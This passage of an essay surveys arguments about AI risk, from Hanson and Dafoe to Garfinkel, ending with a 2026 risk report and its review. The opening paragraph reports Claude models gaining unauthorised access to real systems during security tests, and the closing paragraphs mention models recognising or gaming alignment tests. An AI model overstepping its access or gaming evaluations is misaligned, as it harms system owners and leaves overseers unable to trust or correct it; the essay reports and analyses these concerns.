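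Each service would still need to do its own job acceptably, and giving an AI a narrow task does not always keep its behaviour narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributed them partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents do not directly test Drexler's proposal, because these were general models given a limited job with their cyber safeguards deliberately switched off, but they do suggest that it isn't enough to limit what an AI is for.

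The economist Robin Hanson questioned in 2019 whether misaligned AI would be catastrophic. Economists have long studied what happens when people hire agents who know more than they do and want different things. Hanson noted that the employer's losses in these studies tend to be limited, even when the agent is cleverer. Partly aligned AI might then be good enough, just as companies survive employees who don't fully share their goals. But employees work under laws that other people can enforce, so the comparison is much less reassuring if the AI systems could together overpower whoever enforces the law.

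Good institutions are the most serious candidate for a substitute. Dafoe wrote in his 2018 agenda that building the right institutions, among which he counted norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with his four catastrophic risks, one of which is misaligned AI. He thought the right institutions would let people radically reduce the risks and plausibly eliminate them, and that perhaps only "a technical miracle" would be enough otherwise.

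The right institutions would address misalignment largely by getting developers to solve it, so politics would not replace alignment. Dafoe wanted the people who build AI to have the time, resources and incentives to make it beneficial. If alignment proved impossible, the institutions would have to stop everyone from building the dangerous systems. In either case, "the right institutions" means institutions that succeed, so the claim that they would be enough is close to true by definition. It includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to create them.

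Dafoe's claim that institutions are necessary is more informative, because it implies that a technical solution will probably fail if nothing makes developers use it or stops its owners from abusing power. His exception for a miracle might cover an alignment method so cheap that everybody adopted it and so good at promoting cooperation that no new rules were needed.

In 2020, Dafoe wrote that safety work and managing competition can sometimes substitute for each other. In the earlier example from the race model, with a lead of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, halving either the cost of safety or the enmity between the teams reduces that chance to 40 percent, and halving both reduces it to zero. A world that is bad at diplomacy could therefore compensate with better alignment research, or the other way round.

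Technical safety work and governance work can also be complements, which make each other more valuable. Dafoe's example was technology for verifying what an AI system does, which could help countries check that others were keeping an agreement. Understanding how competition creates danger could also help safety researchers choose what to work on.

Real institutions may be far from the right ones. In a comment on Critch's post, Filan warned that established companies sometimes capture their regulator, which then treats them leniently and obstructs new competitors. He wanted people to judge each demand for regulation on its merits. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, thought some good rules could come quickly. Medical companies must document how they develop and test their products, and a regulator can audit these records and block a sale. Governments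 could require the same of AI companies without waiting for advances in AI research.

### Importance, leverage and shifting reasons

Even a large risk may be a poor thing to work on if nobody can do much about it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, accepted that AI would probably transform the world but denied that this alone was a good reason to work on it. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well for people today. That man may not have been able to do anything useful. To have leverage over the distant future, a person has to find something whose outcome is still open and will foreseeably last.

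Few things pass this test. Garfinkel thought that hardly any human choices had lasted even several centuries, and that the major religions were the most prominent exceptions. It is also hard to know in advance what would be good to make permanent, since a rule that suits one century may be harmful in another. Garfinkel thought AI might well make war more likely, but nobody had done enough research to be confident, and even a fairly large war might have little effect on the very long run. He admitted that this was a somewhat callous way to think. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now can reject this test, because a war that kills millions would be terrible whatever its long-run effects.

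Garfinkel also warned about "justification drift". If a community stays equally interested in AI while its reasons keep changing, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. He compared such drift to a warning light in a car, which is a reason to check the engine but doesn't prove that anything is broken.

The survey by Clarke and his colleagues shows something like this warning sign. Since joining the field, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the scenario in which one AI suddenly takes over. Most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. There may be good reasons for the change. People may have learned that AI was developing more gradually than they expected, or decided that another kind of catastrophe would probably happen first. Some of the newer concerns are also older than they seem. The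 first draft of Dafoe's agenda dates from July 2017, and Bostrom wrote about competition destroying human values in 2004.

When Lempel and colleagues interviewed Garfinkel in 2020, he found many of the newer arguments about AI safety plausible but not developed in enough detail. Some depended on "a couple of blog posts", and he would not have felt comfortable recommending that people spend millions of dollars on that basis alone. He was mainly discussing misaligned AI, but the same criticism applies to some arguments about problems that would remain after alignment, including Dai's forum posts about human values. It applies much less to the arguments about misuse and racing, which Brundage, Armstrong and their colleagues had analysed in detail. Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance were among the best areas to work in. He knew of no cause that offered a sure way to improve the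 distant future, and he had estimated in 2018 that probably fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with the very long term in mind.

### The premise in 2026

Researchers have not yet solved alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

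Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

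If the risk is low because the models' capability is limited, it will rise as they improve unless alignment or safeguards improve too. It may be hard to tell when alignment has improved enough. Cotra observes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that a model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. A government that waited for researchers to solve alignment before dealing with coups, war and inequality would therefore have no clear signal to begin.
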